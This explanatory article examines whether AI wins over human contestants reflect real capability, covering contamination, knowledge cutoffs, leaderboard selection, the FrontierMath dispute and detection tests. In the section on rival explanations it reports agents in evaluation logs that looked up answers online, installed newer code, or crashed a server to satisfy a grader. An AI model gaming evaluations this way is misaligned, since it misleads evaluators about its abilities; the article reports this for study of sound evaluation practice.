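# When AI agents beat human teams: contamination, knowledge cutoffs and what the wins show

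## What a win over human teams claims, and what else could explain it

In July 2026, an OpenAI system outscored all 12 human finalists in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual programming championship in Tokyo. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

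Whether that result shows programming ability depends on facts that aren't in the score, such as whether the system could have seen the problems before and what resources the finalists had. Since 2025, developers have reported similar wins in programming contests, machine-learning competitions and research tasks. The same doubts apply to all of these wins, but to some more than others.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

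Each of these systems uses a language model, a program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing and code, called its training data. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a terminal or a web browser. It works on a task over many steps, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input and sets how many attempts it makes.

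A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon of interest. In the paper's example, GSM8K, the tasks are grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the correct answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

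A claim about what a model can do is nearly always about that model in a particular harness, and changing the harness can change the score a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive logic puzzles, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI then ran the same model with two settings of its own, which kept the reasoning between steps and summarised old material instead of cutting it off, and reported 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

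Contamination occurs when a model has been exposed to a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a way that raises its score without raising its ability on new tasks of the same kind. A common safeguard is to use problems that first appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which, according to the developer, its training data contain little or nothing. Such problems should be new to the model, but outsiders cannot verify the cutoff date. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) proposes a form for disclosing how an evaluator controlled for leaks, and in its worked example the entry that depends on the cutoff is marked "unknown" for this reason.

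### What counts as real capability

For these claims, real capability means performance that carries over to new tasks of the same kind under stated conditions, including the time limit, the tools and the number of attempts.

A single win is weak evidence that an agent will do as well in other contests. Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, entered its ALE-Agent in a four-hour AtCoder optimisation contest in December 2025, and the agent finished ahead of 804 human participants. In earlier contests it had placed between 8th and 53rd, and its rating corresponded to about 66th place among active users, according to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026). The rating is probably a better guide than the win to how the agent would do in a typical contest, although improvements to the agent between contests may explain part of the gap between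 the two.

A claim about a whole profession is much larger than a claim about one contest. AtCoder's algorithm problems ask for exact, efficient solutions to mathematically hard puzzles, and the competitive programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, describes them as heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement. Paid programmers spend much of their time on unclear requirements and old code, which the contest leaves out. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports a crushing defeat but also says that human programmers "aren't obsolete". Other language-model benchmarks often differ from real work too. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

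### Four other explanations of a win

Angulo and colleagues open with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and one with prior access to the answer key. Nobody can tell from the score which student reasoned. Similarly, when an agent beats people, four other explanations need to be ruled out before ability is the natural one.

The agent may have recalled the solution from its training data, even if that data didn't include the benchmark file itself. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and solution write-ups as contamination, and people publish many write-ups of well-known contest problems.

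Retrieving the solution during the run has the same effect. An agent with web access can find it online, and an agent without web access can find it if someone left the answer in a file within reach. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates models. They found agents that had looked up walkthroughs for security puzzles, and others that had installed a newer version of the code they had to repair. Such cases decided the outcome in only 0.3% and 0.1% of the logs on the two benchmarks, though they give both figures as lower bounds. Other evaluators have seen larger effects. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, cites the company Scale AI, which saw performance fall by about 15% when it blocked its agents from Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.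 A knowledge cutoff does not prevent this kind of retrieval, because the agent can use whatever material it can reach during the test.

With a scorer exploit, the agent gets a high score from the grading program without doing the task as intended. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the agent is supposed to attack a server through a particular known flaw, but in at least 4.8% of the logs it succeeded by just crashing the server. Angulo and colleagues distinguish retrieval from grader gaming by whether the agent changed what it knew about the answer or what the scorer did with an answer already fixed. This distinction is useful in practice because cutting off the network blocks web searches but doesn't fix a weak grader.

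An uneven comparison can produce a win even if the agent did the task properly. The people may have had less time, weaker tools or little reason to try hard. Or the developer may have compared the best of the agent's many attempts (called best-of-k) with one attempt by each person.

Published documents seldom give enough detail to tell which of these explanations is right. Angulo and colleagues audited 38 documents: developers' system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluation reports. Only 13% fully stated the harness, its version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them. In 21 of the documents, the agent had some way to find answers during the run, but only one of these fully described the controls against that. These rates are rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed, especially about which documents the question of retrieval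 applied to.

### Four kinds of human comparison

"Beat human teams" can describe four quite different arrangements.

| Comparison | Where the human score comes from | Most serious rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Live contest | People who receive the same new problems at the same time as the agent | Uneven comparison |
| Retrospective comparison | The leaderboard of a contest that has already ended | Recall from training |
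| Recruited baseline | People whom the evaluator hires or invites to do the tasks | Uneven comparison |
| Best published result | The top score in the research literature | Uneven comparison, in the form of a weak opponent |

If the organisers keep the problems secret, no public solution exists until a live contest ends. An agent can bring general technique from its training, as people do, but not the answer. The human opposition at the AtCoder finals is also strong, because AtCoder invites the 12 people in each division with the best results from the previous year's contests. The terms of the contest may still favour the agent, even if everyone follows the same rules. In the heuristic division, finalists spend two days on one open-ended problem, and the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* bar submissions between 22:00 and 08:00. People can sleep through those hours without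 losing a chance to submit, but the rule does not in itself stop a machine from computing through them.

Retrospective comparison is easier to run, and evaluators can repeat it at will, but by then the problems and their solutions may have circulated for months. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports both a retrospective and a live comparison from one project. The model Ultra-CC scored 502 on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, where the gold-medal threshold had been 438.3. Information about those problems may have reached its training data. The developers then built a version for the 2026 olympiad and ran it during the event, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600; the best human scored 498.27. The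 2026 result is stronger evidence, though the developers had tailored the system to the competition.

Evaluators who recruit people for a human baseline can use private tasks, which makes the model less likely to have seen the answers, but the comparison then depends heavily on who is recruited. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks evaluators to publish the uncertainty in the human score and any differences between the human and model versions of the test. It also covers pay, giving an hourly rate plus a performance bonus as an example. Without such details, readers cannot tell whether "human level" means the level of a motivated specialist or a tired volunteer. Bean and colleagues found that only 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed included a comparison with a human baseline.

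The best published result is sometimes easy to beat. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had a language model write simple methods for prediction tasks on which scientists had published deep-learning results. The simple methods recovered a median of 95.5% of the gap between a trivial predictor and the published model, and in 12 studies the median simple method matched or beat the published model. Outscoring a paper of that kind is a low bar. Recall is less of a concern, because an agent that only copies the published method should match its score, not beat it. An agent could beat it by exploiting a flaw in the scorer, so the grader is worth checking whenever the margin is surprising.

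### How much a leak is worth

A leak need not cover the whole benchmark to change the outcome. If *c* is the share of tasks that leaked, then

observed score = (1 − *c*) × clean score + *c* × leaked score

where the clean score is the agent's result on tasks that did not leak and the leaked score its result on those that did. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks leaked, and the agent solves 40% of the clean tasks and 90% of the leaked ones. The reported score is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 32 + 18 = 50%.

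A human team that scores 45% on both clean and leaked tasks would lose to this agent by five points on the leaderboard but beat it by five on the clean tasks. If only ten of the 100 tasks had leaked, the two would have tied, since 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 90 = 45.

When tasks carry different weights, *c* is the leaked share of the points, so a single leaked problem can make it large in a short contest. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists problem E as worth 2,500 of the 8,300 points, about 30%. Without that problem, the OpenAI system would still lead the July contest by 5,800 points to 4,300.

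Rankings among models are more reliable than the worked example suggests. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models, mostly from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, on the original items of four benchmarks and again on reworded versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. Two separate checks agreed that a model had gained more from leaks than its rivals in only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairings. If every model has seen the same items, all the scores rise together and the order stays the same. A human team that has not seen the items gets no such increase, so the full inflation in the agent's score counts as an advantage over the team.

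A model trained on a benchmark's questions can still score well below 100% on it. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on data that included six entire benchmarks, each repeated three times. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on a similar amount of clean data. The gain varied by benchmark. The score rose from 21.7% to 40.0% on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but did not change on problems from the 2023 AMC, a related competition.

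An evaluator who knows which tasks leaked can drop them and score the rest. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) call the difference between the full score and the clean-subset score the estimated performance gain, which in the worked example is 50 − 40 = 10 points. This correction is sound only if the leaked tasks were about as hard as the others. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a test score as part true performance and part contamination, and they showed in simulations that the correction fails when the hard tasks are the ones that leaked. If the agent would have solved only 10% of the 20 leaked tasks unaided, its true score on all 100 would be 34%, and the clean-subset score would overstate it by six points. If it would have solved 90% of them unaided, the leak did not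 raise its score and the reported 50% was right.

All of this requires a list of the leaked tasks. Commercial developers often do not specify where their training data came from, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so outside evaluators often cannot compile that list from the data.

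## How a benchmark's solutions get into a model

Developers build a language model in stages, and test solutions can enter at each one. The first stage, pretraining, uses a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate worked answers, and reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Finally, the developer chooses which of several versions to release, and that choice can also raise a test score.

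### Copies in web text

People post benchmark problems online, often next to the official solutions, and web crawlers collect those pages for pretraining. A model trained on the same text enough times can complete it from memory, including the answer.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had memorised MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. They cut each problem off after 60% of its length and had the model continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly without having seen the full question. The figures for Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, both models' completion rates were 0%. Lucky guesses might explain a few of Qwen's completions on MATH-500,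 but they can't explain a rate of 54.6%.

The study also explains a result from other researchers, who had found that Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score rose after reinforcement learning even with random rewards, while Llama gained little or nothing. Perhaps Qwen was so good at maths that almost any training brought the skill out, or perhaps the training made it recite memorised answers. To test which explanation was right, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems at random. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems, but random rewards gave no reliable gain.

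They trace the effect to a safety limit in the training algorithm, which pulls a word's probability back if it drifts more than 20% from its earlier value. For a word with probability 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, so the pulls roughly cancel out. For a word with probability 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit can only pull the probability up. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write, including memorised answers.

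The completion test is stronger evidence of a leak than the second experiment. The second experiment used arithmetic, which differs from competition maths, so it doesn't fully rule out skill as the explanation. Much of the gain from random rewards also came from the model getting used to the chat format, which had lowered its starting score.

### Near-duplicates that filters miss

Developers try to remove test items from their training data, usually by deleting text that shares a long run of characters or words with an item. A paraphrase, a translation or the same puzzle with new names often passes this filter.

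In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for these near-duplicates in the published training data of the Olmo 3 model. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data for the texts closest in meaning to each test item, then had a language model judge whether each text posed the same task as the item. They found near-duplicates for 76% of the test problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search tool that tolerates changes of wording, lists another 36 benchmark items that only the tolerant search had flagged.

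Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples are near-duplicates of a given MBPP item. To measure the effect on scores, they applied this rate to MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four near-duplicates of each puzzle in one half of MuSR. On the other half, accuracy was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training, even though the models had seen no near-duplicates of those puzzles. In Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the cleanly trained model got worse, so the results for the two Qwen models are more convincing. The rate may be too high for original contest problems, which have fewer natural equivalents than MBPP's simple Python exercises.

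Dropping the leaked tasks may not be enough to correct a score, because training on near-duplicates of some tasks also raises the score on the others.

### Post-training on tasks close to the test

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, and developers select that text for the skills they want, so a few hundred test items can make up a noticeable share of it. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team reports scores. The model had in effect practised on the test, with rewards for correct answers. The team has since fixed the error.

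It isn't clear how much this raised Olmo 3's published score. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the model on exact copies of half the benchmark, its accuracy rose from 36.9% to 48.4% on that half and to 43.4% on the other. Olmo 3 had already been trained on many of these puzzles, so the experiment may understate the effect on a model that had been trained on none of them.

Training data can also closely resemble a test without containing any of it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They fine-tuned a model on data from the site and tested it on ArenaHard, a separate set of similar questions. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little benefit on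 other kinds of task.

### Synthetic data from a model that has seen the test

Developers often have a strong "teacher" model write problems and worked solutions to train a new "student" model. If the teacher has memorised test items, it may reproduce them in altered form, and the student then learns them in fine-tuning even though its data included no benchmark files. As Spiesberger and colleagues point out, many developers now use models to rephrase training text on a large scale, so commercial training data probably contain more near-duplicates than Olmo 3's.

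The closest thing to a measurement comes from another of their MuSR experiments. They generated altered versions of half the puzzles and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write out the reasoning for each. Fine-tuning on this material raised Olmo 3's accuracy from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves of the benchmark, about as much as training on exact copies did. Fine-tuning on texts that resembled the puzzles without duplicating them changed accuracy by less than three percentage points.

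In this experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher material based on the test. A teacher that had only partly memorized a test would presumably pass on less. Some of the gain may come from ordinary learning from Claude's reasoning, since a better teacher produced a larger gain.

### Privileged access: the FrontierMath dispute

A developer that has the test can train a model on it, commission similar problems, or try every new version of the model on it and keep the changes that raise the score. In January 2025, a dispute began over whether OpenAI had gained such an advantage on FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished maths problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

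Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not even to email about the problems. According to Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, OpenAI presented its model o3 on 20 December with a score of just over 25%, while earlier models had scored below 2%. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

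The following month an Epoch contractor complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known about the funding. The post also relayed a second-hand report that OpenAI had the problems and answers. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in reply. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions and said there was a verbal agreement not to train on them.

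Besiroglu also mentioned a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that this set was still in development and that Epoch had not yet verified the 25% score independently, although he personally believed it.

Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the full terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them. The contract had required Epoch to get OpenAI's consent before naming it publicly, but Epoch had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying.

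In a forum post, bruce quotes a statement from "Nat from OpenAI" saying that OpenAI did not train on FrontierMath or anything derived from it, and did not use it to guide o3's development. Nat says staff downloaded the problems long after they had frozen the training data, and looked at o3's results only after they had picked the final version. If this is accurate, neither training on the benchmark nor choosing a version by its score explains the 25%, but outsiders had no way to check it.

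Critics were not satisfied. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of AI companies' claims, told Fortune that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful", and called on OpenAI to disclose how much it had trained, directly or indirectly, on the material. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, wrote of the benchmark's "collapse". Others argued that a promise not to train on the problems did not address the main advantage of having access to them. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argues that a company that can run a private benchmark whenever it likes can use the scores to steer development, which it cannot do if the evaluator tests only finished models. One contributor doubted that even a written agreement would help, because nobody could check that OpenAI was keeping to it.

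Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. The main technical safeguard, the holdout set, prevents OpenAI from training on Epoch's solutions to those 50 problems, but a company that has the problem statements could still pay mathematicians to solve them. *Open open benchmarks* (Lars Ericson, 2025) proposes benchmarks free of confidentiality agreements, which would give every developer equal access but would also put the problems on the web for anyone to train on.

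None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. However, when OpenAI announced the 25% score, no other organisation had measured it, and OpenAI had the answers and stood to gain from the result.

### Choosing the version with the best public score

Testing many versions and publishing only the best result raises the reported score even if no test material enters training. Every score is partly luck, and the highest of many is likely to be a lucky one.

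Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test versions of their models privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. To see how much luck matters, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

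The size of the advantage depends on how widely the scores spread. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the best of two scores is on average 0.56*σ* above the mean, the best of ten 1.5*σ* and the best of 27 about 2*σ*. The identical copies had error margins of roughly ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, *σ* is about 11, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above the mean by luck alone. Scores for versions that differ in quality will spread more widely, so the best will gain more, but part of that gain will reflect what voters prefer.

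The site's operators dispute the spread. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the claim that private testing can add 100 points, arguing that the figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a separate rebuttal, describes a simulation in which 50 identical submissions differed negligibly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes its own simulation inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These objections weaken the 100-point figure but not the experiment with identical copies.

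LMArena also said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software blogger Simon Willison replied that companies could still submit dozens of models, release the highest scorer and leave the other results unpublished.

A developer can also tune a version of a model to a leaderboard's voters. An "experimental chat version" of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, and fell to fifth when the site adjusted for length and formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. LMArena then said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. The unmodified model came 32nd, according to a social-media post reproduced in *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

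The developer of a competition agent could gain in the same way by submitting many versions to the contest's scoreboard. Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026) avoided this in *AgentGA*, which tested an agent on 16 past contests from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The agent used tests on the training data to choose among its solutions, and the researchers submitted its choices to Kaggle only after every run had finished.

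### Where learning ends and contamination begins

Human contestants also work through past problems and memorise standard techniques, and nobody regards that as cheating, so it would be inconsistent to object when a model learns from the same material. People disagree about which kinds of exposure go beyond this ordinary preparation.

Spiesberger and colleagues define contamination broadly. They count a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item, even if the training item poses a more general problem. By that standard, much of a human contestant's preparation would count as contamination. They are concerned because the gains from training on such duplicates seldom carried over to related benchmarks, a pattern they call shallow generalisation.

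The evidence for that pattern is mixed. On the benchmark paired with MuSR, Olmo 3 scored close to chance both before and after training, so a small improvement in ability might not have shown. Training on near-duplicates of MBPP items raised accuracy on HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, from 55.3% to 67.0%, but training on exact copies brought no such gain. The model seems to have learned from the near-duplicates in the ordinary way and memorised the exact copies.

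The researchers also raise an objection to their own project, which is that poor performance on unfamiliar tasks may not matter in practice if developers can train models on every common kind of task. That is a reasonable defence of a model's usefulness, but anyone who accepts it should not treat a high score as evidence of how the model will handle a new kind of problem.

One proposal distinguishes knowing a method from knowing the answer to a particular task. This distinction works well for a maths problem with a single numerical answer, but less well for a Kaggle contest, in which teams predict hidden values from a dataset and the winners often publish a write-up. For example, the winner of a contest to predict hourly bicycle hire might report averaging several decision-tree models, which is standard advice, and modelling commuters and tourists separately, which suits this dataset. The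 same write-up might also mention a column that accidentally reveals some of the hidden values.

Apart from that column, the write-up contains only methods. But the contest was largely a search for the methods that work on this dataset, and the write-up includes the result of that search, so an agent that has read it can skip work that took the human teams weeks. The proposed line would still count a model that had read everything except the column as uncontaminated.

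It is useful to ask whether knowledge from a winner's write-up would help on a different dataset, and whether the other human teams could have had it before the deadline. The answers can differ. If the winner invented a technique that works on many datasets, a model that learns it from the write-up has gained a real ability and should do better in future contests. But the model still has an unfair advantage over the teams on the old leaderboard, who competed before the technique was public.

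*AgentGA* reports that its agent ranked above 71% of the human teams on average across 16 contests. AIDE, an older agent running the same underlying model, ranked above 58%. Any write-ups in that model's training data could explain part of the agents' lead over the human teams, but probably not the gap between the two agents, since they share the model.

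## Testing whether a model has seen the solutions

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer whether a model has seen a set of solutions. The tests differ mainly in what the tester needs: the training data, the probabilities the model assigns to a text, or only the model's answers.

### Searching the training data

A developer can search its own training data for benchmark items, usually by checking for n-gram overlap. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a model splits text into). The developer lists every n-gram in the benchmark, searches each training document for them, and either deletes the matching documents or marks the affected test items as contaminated.

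Developers disagree about how long the run should be. OpenAI counted a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4, according to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The developers of K2-Horizon, a family of open models, used 8-grams. They searched for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. The highest share of matching documents in any of their datasets was 0.026%, though they acknowledge in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated items.

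Some evaluators give each test item a contamination score instead of a yes or no. Singh and colleagues compare several ways to do this in their study of evaluation data. Suppose a 40-word question shares a run of 12 words with a training document. A search for 13-grams finds no match, but a search for 8-grams finds five, because a 12-word run contains five of them. The score is 30% if the evaluator counts words (12 of 40) and 15% if the evaluator counts 8-grams (5 of 33). A 20% threshold would flag the question only if the evaluator counts words.

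A small *n* produces false positives, especially for code, which is full of stock phrases. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on average, 76.9% of the 7-grams in GitHub files held out of a training set also occurred in that training set. Multiple-choice tests can produce false positives too, because unrelated questions can have the same answer options.

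Checking for shared *n*-grams misses paraphrases when *n* is large. One GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and Yang and colleagues give a version that begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The two versions require the same calculation but never share more than four words in a row.

Yang and colleagues tested how much a model could gain from such text. They had a language model rewrite test questions until the overlap check no longer matched them, then trained Llama 2 13B on the rewritten questions. Its GSM8K score rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, or to 80.9% when the questions were translated into Chinese instead. The model went through the rewritten MMLU questions 16 times, so an accidental leak would produce far smaller gains. But the results show that a model can be badly contaminated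 even when an n-gram check finds no matches.

Searching by meaning finds more, as Spiesberger and colleagues showed with the near-duplicates in Olmo 3's data. The search compares embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and a language model then judges the closest matches. The judging step matters because even among the closest pairs, with a similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates. The judging model also missed about 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which one problem was a special case of the other. The method takes a lot of computation. Embedding 260 gigabytes of text, a small part of Olmo 3's training data, took eight high-end processors about two days.

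A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the makers of a benchmark put in its files, so that a developer can find and delete every document containing it from the training data without having a copy of the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends strict filtering of this kind. Outsiders can also ask a model to complete the string. If it can, it was probably trained on a file that contained the string, though not necessarily one with the solutions.

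The filter misses any copy that lacks the string, such as a problem someone pasted into a forum without it. Contestants' write-ups of old programming contests almost never include the string.

### Membership inference from token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a tester can combine these to compute the probability of any text. Training raises the probability of the texts in the training data. Membership inference uses this effect to estimate whether a given text was among them. The tester computes a score from the model's probabilities and labels the text "seen" if the score exceeds a threshold.

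The simplest score is the average log-probability of all the tokens, but predictable prose scores high even if the model has never seen it. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Min-K%, which uses only the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few very improbable words, while a text from the training data contains fewer.

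To compute it, the tester feeds the text to the model, records the probability of each token given the ones before it, keeps the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and averages their logarithms:

Min-K%(*x*) = (1/*E*) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens kept and *E* is their number. Shi and colleagues found that *k* = 20 worked best. In a ten-token sentence, that means the two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.04 and 0.01, the natural logarithms are −3.2 and −4.6 and the score is −3.9. If the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.0001, the score is −8.1, and the sentence is more likely to be new to the model.

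Researchers usually report such a detector's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Min-K% averaged 0.72 on WikiMIA, a test set that Shi and colleagues built from Wikipedia articles about events. The "seen" articles came from before 2017 and the "unseen" ones from 2023 or later, after the developers had trained the models.

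### Why date differences imitate membership

That split guarantees that the newer articles are new to the model, but it also makes the two groups differ in content as well as membership. The newer articles mention people, products and events that did not exist when the older ones appeared, which alone makes their text harder for a model to predict.

Duan and colleagues tested five methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. They used the Pythia models, whose training data are public, and compared training texts with held-back texts from the same sources and period. For models of up to 12 billion parameters, the AUC (0.5 is chance) stayed below 0.6 on every source except GitHub code, where it reached about 0.7. Min-K%, one of the five methods, scored 0.517 for the largest model on Wikipedia.

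They then replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles with ones from August 2023 or later and changed nothing else. The score for Min-K% rose to 0.719, and another method's rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The detectors were now telling old articles from new ones, which is a different task from detecting whether a model was trained on an article. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the exact conditions of the earlier studies, so they do not attribute all the earlier success to dates. But 0.719 is very close to the average Shi and colleagues had reported, and *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) independently concluded that Min-K% separates time periods and does not detect membership.

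A detector with an AUC just above 0.5 is of little use for checking a benchmark. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks leaked, and the detector flags 30% of the leaked tasks and 20% of the clean ones, which gives an AUC of 0.55. It flags six leaked tasks and 16 clean ones, so nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong, and it misses the other 14 leaked tasks.

Duan and colleagues offer two reasons for the poor results. First, models train on so much text, usually only once, that a single document leaves little trace. Detection improved when a model had trained on its data several times. Second, "unseen" documents share many phrases with seen ones, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

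Paraphrasing causes problems for these detectors too. Duan and colleagues replaced some of the words in training texts with close equivalents. At a threshold where the detectors flagged 10% of texts the model had never seen, they flagged only about 2% to 8% of the altered training texts.

Later work has found conditions under which membership inference works better, but they seldom apply to a contest. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that it works when the tester pools the faint signals from many documents. That may help with a library of books, but a contest with five problems gives the tester little to pool. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that stronger attacks can succeed on pretrained models, but the tester must train reference models for comparison, which few outsiders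 could afford.

Detectors from 2026 have not settled the matter. *Gap-K%* (2026) still uses WikiMIA, whose labels are based on dates, but it also uses MIMIR, the collection Duan and colleagues released. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives average AUCs for Min-K% of 0.56 to 0.62 on original texts and 0.53 to 0.58 on paraphrases, depending on text length. The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Detection tends to improve with model size, so it may work better on the largest commercial models, but outsiders can't check this without knowing what those models were trained on.

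### Comparing the published order with random ones

One test based on probabilities does come with a guarantee against false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the items in a benchmark file. A model trained on the file several times may have learned that order as well as the items, and if so, it will assign the published order a higher probability than other orders.

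The tester joins the items into one long text in the published order and has the model compute its probability, then shuffles the items at random and repeats the calculation, say 99 times. If *m* is the number of shuffled versions and *b* the number that the model finds likelier than the published one, the p-value is

*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

If the published order beats all 99 shuffled versions, *p* = 1/100, which is the chance of that result if the model has never seen the file. If three shuffled versions beat it, *p* = 4/100. The probability that the model has never seen the file also depends on how plausible a leak was to begin with, so the p-value alone doesn't give it.

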